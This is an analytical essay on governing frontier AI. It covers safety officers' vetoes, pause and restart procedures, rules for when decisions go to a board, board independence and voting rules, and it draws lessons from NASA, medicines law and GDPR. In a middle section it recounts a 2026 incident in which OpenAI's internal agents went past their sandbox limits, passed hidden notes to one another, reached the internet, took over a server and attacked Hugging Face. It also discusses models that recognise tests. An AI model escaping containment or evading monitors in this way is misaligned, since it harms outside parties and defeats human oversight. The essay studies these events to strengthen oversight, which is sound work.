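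The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main proposal was that NASA establish an independent authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check launch readiness, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained the idea to Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

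Waivers mattered because NASA had come to rely on them. By 2003 the shuttle had more than 3,200 waivers for items on its list of critical parts, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which the board admired, grants few waivers. Its programme managers cannot relax a requirement unless both the engineers responsible for it and a separate compliance organisation agree.

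The Columbia board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in a letter when one is ready. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The difference is encouraging, but the two groups probably flew different rockets on different budgets, so independent checking is unlikely to explain all of it.

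NASA put its new authority in the office of its chief engineer, which made it independent of the shuttle programme but not of NASA. According to SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed the agency's reforms accepted this arrangement because it took technical requirements out of the direct control of the shuttle's managers.

AI companies have powers much like NASA's power to grant waivers. Someone decides whether a framework applies to a model and whether the model has crossed a threshold, and someone can change the threshold. If a release board must approve launches but has no say over the thresholds, executives can avoid a refusal by changing the threshold that would have led to it.

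### The Qualified Person

European medicines law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, a named professional with scientific training and practical experience. The company cannot sell a batch of medicine until this person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the medicine's marketing authorisation.

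The Qualified Person therefore does not have to show that a batch is dangerous. If a test record is missing, the batch stays in the warehouse until someone finds the record or repeats the test. At Thiokol, by contrast, the lack of data on cold seals counted against the engineers who wanted to wait.

An AI safety officer could have the same power to refuse a release as the Qualified Person who certifies batches of medicine, but would find it harder to use. Regulators have already approved the medicine, so the Qualified Person mostly checks that a batch matches an agreed specification. There is no agreed specification for a safe frontier model, so the officer has to judge whether the standard is adequate as well as whether the model meets it. Refusing a model can also delay a company's main product, whereas a drug manufacturer loses one batch.

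### Pausing and restarting

Launches are scheduled, but a training run can go wrong when no board is meeting. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a procedure for this in an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence. She takes no position on whether the government should have such a project, and most of the procedure would also work in a company.

Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. The employee would contact one designated person, who would halt the run. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and the person on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of halting the run. The US president could also order a halt through the same person.

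A longer pause would need more senior support. For example, the employee might have to write a justification for the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. If the problem was still unresolved by then, the board would decide whether to extend the pause.

To restart the run, the technical teams would present a safety case to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring more than a simple majority to approve it. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, two members could keep the run stopped.

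Early in the pause, the employee needs support from senior staff to keep the run stopped, but once the matter reaches the board, the developers need the board's support to restart the run. This is sensible because a false alarm that lasts an hour wastes relatively little, and by the time the board is involved, several people have examined the threat and found it credible.

Someone might use safety as a pretext for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. This would protect better against sabotage but take longer to stop a dangerous model. The choice depends partly on how fast a model could do serious harm, which experts disagree about.

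Other industries have long let junior workers stop work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it over a quality or safety problem, and many construction and manufacturing firms let workers refuse unsafe tasks. But such a right can have little effect in practice. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators found that this did not reflect reality, and people at NASA sometimes disregarded safety time-outs.

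Deciding what evidence should end a pause is harder. Checking that the model has stopped doing whatever caused the alarm is not enough, because developers in a hurry can train away the behaviour without fixing its cause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches may reinforce bad behaviour and lead to deception. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. A good case for restarting would therefore explain why the behaviour occurred and include tests that the developers had not used while fixing it.

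The board also needs to decide how much risk it will accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable number, and Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set one. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If the board insisted on a full case, a pause could last for years.

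### The case against a strong veto

Long pauses do harm by delaying useful models. A model that can find unknown flaws in browsers, as Astra did, can help defenders fix them before attackers find them. Other models may speed up medical research or save people tedious work. People who would have benefited rarely learn that a committee held a model back, whereas accidents get wide attention, so a safety officer may refuse too often.

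A strong veto also gives one person or a small group a lot of power. An officer who dislikes the company's strategy could block a product and claim safety as the reason. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this danger by limiting her board to technical safety. The board could halt a model but not decide how the government should negotiate with rival countries afterwards. She admits that technical safety can't be sharply separated from such policy questions, since fear of falling behind a rival may affect how much risk the board tolerates. Schuett and colleagues note that there may also be legal limits on how much power a company can give away.

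The most difficult objection is that if developers have to prove a model is safe, an officer can always answer that the proof isn't good enough. With present testing methods, the officer will often be right. The Challenger disaster may make such refusals look better than they are on average, because Boisjoly had weak evidence and was right. Other engineers with equally weak evidence may have been wrong, but their cases are less likely to be known because presidential commissions don't investigate unnecessary delays.

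A veto can make other people careless even when the board uses it well. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it.

These objections are good reasons to limit a veto, but they don't show that safety staff should only give advice. Time limits are the simplest answer to excessive delay. A safety officer could stop a release alone for a week, after which the stop would lapse unless a board renewed it. The week should start only when the officer has received the evidence, or the company could use it up by sending the evidence slowly. Some problems take months to understand, so the board needs to be able to renew the stop more than once.

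Requiring the officer to give written reasons for stopping a release helps when the evidence of danger is weak. The officer would have to name the danger, describe the evidence for it and say what would settle the matter. "I am not convinced" would not be enough, and the developers would know what to work on. Thiokol's original recommendation on the Challenger launch did this quite well, because it gave a temperature at which the company would agree to launch. NASA's Mulloy complained that the agency would then be unable to launch until April. That was a fair point about the delay, but it had no bearing on whether the seals would hold. If both sides write down their reasons, it is easier to separate the question of delay from the question of safety.

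An appeal offers some protection against an unreasonable officer, provided the people who hear it don't depend on the launch. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the company's directors override an ethics board if they reach the same majority as the board did. This would stop a bare majority of directors from overruling a unanimous board. Thiokol's private discussion was a kind of appeal, but the company's managers decided it among themselves, and Boisjoly said that nobody asked for his input on the final charts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better model for technical disputes, which sends a disagreement to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and lets the dissenter appeal the result. An AI company could use a similar panel when executives want to overrule a safety officer, and let the officer appeal to the directors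 before the launch.

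## Which decisions have to come before the board

A safety officer can refuse only what someone brings to them. A release board that reviews only public launches first sees a model near the end of its development. That was probably early enough when models only answered questions, because a chatbot in training could hardly affect anything outside the computers it ran on. Companies now train and test models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, installing software and searching for files. An agent can do harm months before the company launches it, or even if the company never does.

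*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of incidents in 2026 in which companies temporarily lost control of their models. Pistillo, Mengesha and their colleagues work at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. All the incidents began with models the companies were using internally, and every leading developer was involved.

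The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the incident with the fullest public record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so a board that reviewed only launches would have had no reason to consider it.

### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

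The first signs came on 8 May, two months before the attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An agent in a training run received a task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to break into the server that supplied the agents with software. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about this, or whether it told anyone who could have stopped the training.

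OpenAI kept training models while this message board existed. In July, after the company had closed the original route, agents it had trained during that period found a new way to pass notes. They may not have learned the habit in training, but the possibility that they did is a good reason to treat continuing a training run as a safety decision.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

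Their advice is easier to understand given that a test like ExploitGym exists to provoke attacks, so an alarm during one is less surprising than it would be elsewhere. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew of harm to another company. But they had learned that agents were operating outside the test's limits, and the decision to continue stayed with whoever was on call.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, restricted what agents could request from the server, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI does not name who approved the restart. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand what the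 agents' messages meant.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Staff then blocked all runs of ExploitGym. OpenAI took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed from the same family. Anyone who orders a halt needs a complete list of the copies in use, and OpenAI does not seem to have had one.

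OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's earlier decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. OpenAI itself is still the main source on the signs in May and the advice of 27 June.

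### Which of these decisions the rules covered

OpenAI had two published frameworks at the time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Preparedness Framework applies to models used internally, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers released models. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the company has a stronger legal reason to follow its rules for launches than its rules for internal use.

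It is unclear whether testing a prototype in a research environment counts as internal deployment. If it does, the Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge the model's capabilities and safeguards, but that is a different question from how to respond to an alarm during a test. The directors' Safety and Security Committee has a wider remit, since its approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security". Resuming tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a company server sounds like such an action. However, OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier problems.

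| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Would it have reached a release board or the directors' committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training continues after a team sees agents on the internet | Unknown | Probably not |
| 27 June | The test continues after an alarm | On-call staff | Probably not |
| 5 July | The server goes offline | Incident responders | No, but stopping should not need approval |
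| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Unknown | Only on a broad reading of the committee's approval right |
| 20–25 July | The test stops, then all work on the main model | Responders at first; unknown for the full halt | No, but stopping should not need approval |
| August | OpenAI pauses and restarts training of models meant for release | Unknown | Probably, because Astra might have been Critical |

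The answers in the last column are inferences from the published rules. If they are right, the decisions OpenAI made after the attack were the most likely to reach a release board.

A launch review would not have dealt with GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack either. The public version of Sol has safeguards against dangerous cyber activity, but OpenAI had removed or reduced them for the test to measure the model's full capabilities. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. A board that approves a model with its safeguards in place learns little about how it will behave without them, so the approval should apply to the model in a particular set-up.

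### Safety cases as a condition for training

After the incident, OpenAI took some of these decisions away from the people on call. Under rules it published in November, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the automatic stop had been in place in May, the run would have stopped as soon as the monitors caught the agents online, and would have resumed only if someone decided to restart it.

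OpenAI's September proposal went further: developers should document a training run's safety before continuing it, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. Because the model changes during training, a safety case that was sound at the start may be out of date a month later. It makes sense to ask for the case again at intervals during the run, as well as at the beginning.

The work planned for Apollo's assessors gives an idea of what such a case might contain. thezvi quotes the four claims that they will examine:

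- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If the model did plan it, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Staff could also use these claims to decide when to stop. Suppose OpenAI had approved its May training runs on the written assumption that agents could not reach the internet. The approval would have lapsed when the internal team saw agents online, because the assumption was false. The team would only have had to report a fact that contradicted the safety case, without working out whether the agents were dangerous, and the developers would then have had to justify continuing. Before the Challenger launch, NASA failed to keep this burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

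Claims about a model's intentions are much harder to check than claims about its internet access. Models may recognise a test and behave differently, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A safety case that rests mainly on good behaviour in tests could therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. For now, cases built on physical limits, such as a missing network connection, deserve more trust, although the agents' route through the software server shows that engineers can be wrong about those limits too.

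Boards also need a rule for when a new safety case is required, since they can't demand one every day. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared industry standards for this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each successive capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

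Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, before they know what a model can do in practice, but it is a general measure. Two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to break into computers, depending on their training, so a board would still need tests of particular dangers.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Companies also use new models to help build their successors. A flaw in one model could affect the next, for instance if the older model writes the newer one's training tasks or judges its answers. By the time anyone notices the flaw, the company may have several models to repair.

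Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic will try out a mild version of the limit on itself.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Anthropic's rule for models that advance the frontier of capability. For 14 days after such a model finishes training, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make the next generation more capable. Staff can use it for security and safety research during that time, once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model.

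Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Two weeks looks short compared with the time OpenAI took to understand its agents. The message board appeared on 12 May, and nearly eight weeks later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand its significance. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered that period. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's agents were still in training and nobody was studying them for this purpose. A team that spent two weeks looking for problems would probably find some of them faster.

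The exemption for safety work may be a bigger weakness than the length. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. That line is often blurred. For example, a program that finds errors in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. But without the exemption, Anthropic would deny its safety researchers their best tool just when they had the most to study, so someone outside the research teams should probably rule on doubtful projects.

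The work can start after 14 days unless somebody objects, so the people examining the model can at most veto the work within that time. They need to be able to extend the wait if they find something they don't understand. Amodei's proposals for legislation would add a firmer check by requiring companies to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they first use it internally, as well as before they release it.

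### The danger of reviewing too much

If every choice in training and testing went to the board, its members would soon stop reading. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week. People review about 50 of these. A board that spent ten minutes on each flag would need more than 400 people working full time, whereas OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time directors.

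An overloaded board might approve almost everything while other teams relied on its checks. It could also hand the reviewing to AI agents, which Pistillo and colleagues warn companies will be tempted to do, partly because people already slow the process down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Wide review would also discourage safety testing, a drawback that is easy to overlook in the Hugging Face case. ExploitGym was itself a safety test, and OpenAI needed tests like it to decide what safeguards its models required. If every such test had to wait for a committee, researchers would run fewer of them and the company would know less about its models. Researchers might also describe risky experiments as routine to avoid the delay.

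### A rule for escalation

Pistillo and colleagues offer a useful starting point by singling out decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as approving an expensive training run, deploying a model internally or externally, or weakening the oversight of agents. But on 27 June the on-call staff apparently did not think they were making a severe mistake, and a rule that relies on people to estimate severity will fail whenever they underestimate it. It is better to base escalation on facts that a tired engineer can recognise at night. Three such facts would cover most of the important cases.

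A decision should go to the board if the company could not easily undo it. The clearest example is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies. The board should also review any decision to let a new model help train its successor. It doesn't need to review an ordinary experiment on an isolated machine, since staff can delete the results and start again.

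A decision should also come before the board when a model gets access that nobody has approved for it, such as to a new network, password or company system. This includes access that the model has taken for itself. Removing a safeguard or switching off a monitor should count as new access too, because it has much the same effect. Agents in a security test are supposed to break into practice targets, so their access should count as new only when it reaches outside the test, for example to the company's software server.

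The last reason to require board review is a new capability, meaning that a model crosses a threshold in the company's framework or does something dangerous that no model the board has reviewed could do. OpenAI's agents took control of the software server by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. That should have been enough to require a new review, even if the flaw was easy to fix.

Under this rule, the internet access in May, the alarm on 27 June and the restart on 7 July would all have gone to the board. The test might have gone there earlier, because it ran without the usual safeguards. The board could still have made the wrong choice. Its members might have agreed with the on-call staff in June, and OpenAI had not yet found the flaw that agents used to escape in July. But a board deciding on the restart would have had reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the server, and responders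 already knew part of the answer.

The person on call should always be able to halt a run alone, but should need someone else's agreement to continue it once one of the three conditions applies. For a brief interruption, a single board member on duty could give that agreement the same day. The full board would need to meet only for serious cases, such as restarting after agents had broken out of a test. This resembles the procedure Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, in which longer pauses involve more senior people.

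The board could reduce its caseload by approving whole classes of work in advance. For example, it might allow any cybersecurity test that runs offline, with monitors switched on and no passwords to shared systems. Researchers could then run hundreds of tests without asking again, as long as they kept to those conditions. Many small changes could still add up to a large one, so staff should compare each new set-up with the one the board last approved, rather than with last week's.

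Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases this would produce. *Not For Private Gain* quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests there could be many at first. If agents were escaping from their tests every week, the board would be overloaded, but the company would also have good reason to stop the tests until it had repaired the barriers.

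## Who sits on the board, who can remove them, and how they vote

A member of a release board can be independent in one way and dependent in another. A professor who has never worked for an AI company may look like an outsider, but if the chief executive can decline to renew her term, she has a reason not to annoy him. An engineer on the company's payroll may feel freer to refuse a launch if nobody can dismiss him for it. Four kinds of independence matter for safety decisions:

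- Independence from management means that executives cannot instruct, punish or dismiss the member.
- Independence from investors means that the member does not profit from the company's growth and owes no duty to the people who do.
- Independence from the team under review means that the member did not build the model and does not work for those who did.
- Independence from the appointing body means that whoever chose the member cannot use reappointment or removal to influence decisions.

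### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The safety committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board oversees the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page that appeared a year after OpenAI's agreement with California. Most of the Foundation's directors therefore oversee a board of which they are members.

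The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. Even if a simple majority of six were enough, the two people who sit only on the Foundation's board would need at least four of the other nine to vote to remove close colleagues, or perhaps themselves.

The directors are fairly independent of management. Altman is the only one who works for the company, as Not For Private Gain notes. The safety committee was less independent at first. Altman was one of the four initial members OpenAI (2024) announced, so he helped oversee his own decisions.

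However, the Foundation relies on the company for staff and resources, which the company must provide free of charge under the memorandum with California. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time directors without their own staff have to depend on the executives' staff.

Independence from investors is weaker still. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, an early member of the safety committee, held personal stakes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a "Frontier Partner".

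In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Both companies are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. A bank that depends on OpenAI's models may want the next one released soon, but it also has more to fear than most companies from a model that is good at hacking.

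None of this proves that any director has put money ahead of safety. Directors of the company may consider only the mission on safety questions, and those who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, which can teach directors the rule but leaves them with the same shares and customers.

One advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who help set the company's budget and strategy can spot a safety problem in a business plan long before anyone asks the Foundation about it. But Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board and observe the company's, get much of the same information without the conflict of duties.

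The committee has also shown some independence in practice. In May 2026, its chair, Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. Outsiders don't know how long the delays were, so they can't tell whether the executives agreed because they had to or because the delays caused them little trouble.

A lawsuit may now align the Foundation's interests more closely with the company's. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which concerns the Hugging Face attack, names both as defendants. If the safety committee concluded that the company had been careless, its findings might help the state win its case against the Foundation.

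### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a publicity move, because OpenAI was facing an uproar over its safety practices. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both may be right, since a critic recruited to improve a company's reputation can still vote against the company.

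On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

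He is less separate from the people he reviews. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which is making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Five years later, this experience is probably more of a help than a conflict. He can question technical claims that most directors would overlook, although he may find it awkward to judge methods he helped create.

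Christiano, an expert in testing models, also remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part there in any model evaluation or in anything concerning OpenAI.

The Foundation's announcement doesn't include the length of his term or the grounds on which the Foundation could remove him. These details matter more for him than for most directors because he is likely to disagree with his colleagues.

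### The dispute over Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make the company's directors less dependent on investors. People disagree about whether it has succeeded. In 2024 Anthropic said its board offered an independent perspective from people who had not developed or carried out the company's plans. Critics replied that the board then consisted of two executives, one investor and one other person. The Trust gained the right to choose a director in autumn 2023 but did not use it until May 2024.

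Defenders thought it fair to call the board independent because the Trust would soon be able to choose three of its five directors. The critics had the better argument at the time, because a right to appoint directors changes nothing until someone uses it. The Trust has since used it, and by July 2026 its appointees held a majority on the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

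Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on which posts Facebook and Instagram may remove. They call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override its decisions.

Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors and can re-elect one another. A trustee who annoys management is therefore safe as long as her colleagues support her, but because terms are short, she could lose her seat within a year if she annoys them. The short terms would be a serious weakness if Anthropic's executives decided whom to renew.

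The shareholders' powers are a bigger problem for independence from investors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement, a power Anthropic presents as a failsafe. Some failsafe is reasonable, since trustees might act foolishly and only the trustees elect their successors. But investors are most likely to unite when the Trust is about to cost them a lot of money, and a long delay to a flagship model might do that. Even the directors the Trust appoints must balance the company's mission against profit, unlike OpenAI's directors when they decide safety questions.

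### The data protection officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a say over releases but no published protection against dismissal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation creates almost the opposite job, with some protection against dismissal but no power to decide. It requires public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. The officer can be an ordinary employee.

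Article 38 of the regulation bars the company from telling the officer how to do the job and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can arise when the other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data.

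An equivalent rule for AI would stop a head of research from also serving as safety officer. It would probably prohibit OpenAI's current arrangement, in which one vice president is responsible for both research and safety.

The protection has a gap, since a company that wants to remove an officer can usually find another reason. Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, citing a restructuring. German law is stricter than the regulation and allows such a dismissal only for a cause serious enough to justify firing someone without notice. The German courts found that a restructuring did not qualify. In 2022 the Court of Justice accepted the stricter rule, as long as a company could still remove an officer who could no longer do the job properly.

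An AI company could write the German rule into its safety officer's contract, which would be useful because AI companies reorganise their safety teams so often. The contract would give weaker protection than the European law, because regulators can fine a company for mistreating its data protection officer but not for breaking a private contract.

The data protection officer can only give advice, which probably makes companies more willing to accept strong job protection for the role. An officer who cannot be fired is much less of a threat if they cannot halt a product. An AI safety officer with a veto needs the protection more, but a company will be more reluctant to give it.

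### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta tried to solve the problem of who appoints the board by putting two organisations between itself and the people who judge its decisions. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, and the trustees manage that company, which holds the board members' contracts. Meta therefore has influence through the trust but doesn't employ the board members.

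Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A committee of the board proposes new members and recommends whether to renew or remove existing ones. Anyone can suggest a candidate, including members of the public.

The board has issued more than 200 decisions on particular posts, all binding on Meta. It has also made over 300 recommendations about Meta's wider policies, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. The figure would be more informative if it separated full from partial adoption.

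Yoshino and Lemos want frontier AI companies to create bodies like Meta's Oversight Board. Members would have fixed terms that end in different years, so that a company could not replace everyone at once. They could be removed only for good cause. The company could not take back the funding, and the body would control its own membership. It would judge the company against standards that the company could not change when they became inconvenient. The standards for Meta's board include international human rights law.

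The two authors belong to the kind of board they recommend, although they admit that it is far from perfect. Their advice on terms and funding applies well to AI companies because it addresses how any company might punish an inconvenient member. Meta's record of compliance is weak evidence that an AI company would comply, because restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a flagship model might cost an AI company billions of dollars.

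The board's procedures would also need to change. Its members must have at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, and two days' notice of a remote one except in an imminent emergency. Some frontier models are released less than eight weeks apart. Publishing opinions, as the board does, is a good way to expose weak reasoning, but an AI board would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

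### Choosing the members

A company setting up a board must first decide whether its members will be insiders or outsiders. Schuett and colleagues think outsiders are freer to put the public's interest first, but expect them to take longer to get information and to learn how the company really works. Employees know whom to ask, but they find it harder to speak openly about risks when the remedy would cost the company money, and senior management can disband a board made up of employees.

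One compromise is to appoint outsiders to the board and attach some of them to the company's teams. An attached member might attend a research project's meetings and report back. After a year, however, the member may have made friends on the team and become less independent of it.

A poor choice of first members can cause a board to fail. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI with eight members, two of them controversial. Staff petitioned for their removal, another member resigned in protest over how Google had set up the council, and Google closed it a week after the announcement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, and that the board should then choose their successors. This keeps the company from gradually changing the board's character, but the board can also end up choosing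 only people who agree with one another.

Their advice on removal is close to the European rule for data protection officers. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and nobody should lose a seat because of a decision on the merits of a case. The same protection should cover reappointment, because otherwise a chief executive could get rid of a member by waiting for a one-year term to expire. A single long, non-renewable term would be simpler.

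Most of the existing boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and has a wider range of knowledge, but its members find it harder to agree. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest has more influence. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Senior people can more easily get executives to listen, although junior people often do the actual work.

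The biggest practical obstacle is time. None of the outside boards in the comparison seemed to require full-time work, and one, at the police equipment company Axon, had only two official meetings a year. Two meetings may be enough to comment on a company's principles, but they are far too few to review training runs, restarts and launches. Full-time members would need a salary, which would make them dependent on whoever pays it, and few qualified people are available. The pool is small enough that Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust.

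### How a voting rule changes the mistakes

Even a well-chosen board will make mistakes, and its voting rule affects which ones. For example, a board might have three reviewers who each flag an unsafe model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 20% of the time. We assume for now that they judge independently.

Suppose a board has three reviewers, each of whom independently misjudges a model 20% of the time, and any one of them can stop a release. An unsafe model gets through only if all three miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time, so the board stops 99.2% of unsafe models. But it also stops 48.8% of safe models, because all three reviewers clear a safe model only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, of the time.

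If a majority of a three-member board can stop a release, the board stops 89.6% of unsafe models and 10.4% of safe ones. If all three members must agree to stop it, the board stops only 51.2% of unsafe models and 0.8% of safe ones.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two ways of choosing projects when reviewers are fallible. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project, so a project the first rejects goes to the second. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which works better depends on how common bad projects are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

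Anthropic's approval rule for Risk Reports is a hierarchy in this sense, because the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve them. Two independent reviewers as accurate as those in the example would stop 96% of unsafe models and 36% of safe ones. The chief executive probably has more reason than the officer to approve, so both figures may be lower in practice.

If the board reviews 100 models and 10 are unsafe, majority voting releases about one unsafe model and stops about nine safe ones. If any one member can stop a release, the board almost never releases an unsafe model, but it stops about 44 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore prevents about one unsafe release and adds about 35 unnecessary stops. By the unrounded figures, it is worth adopting if an unsafe release is at least 36 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

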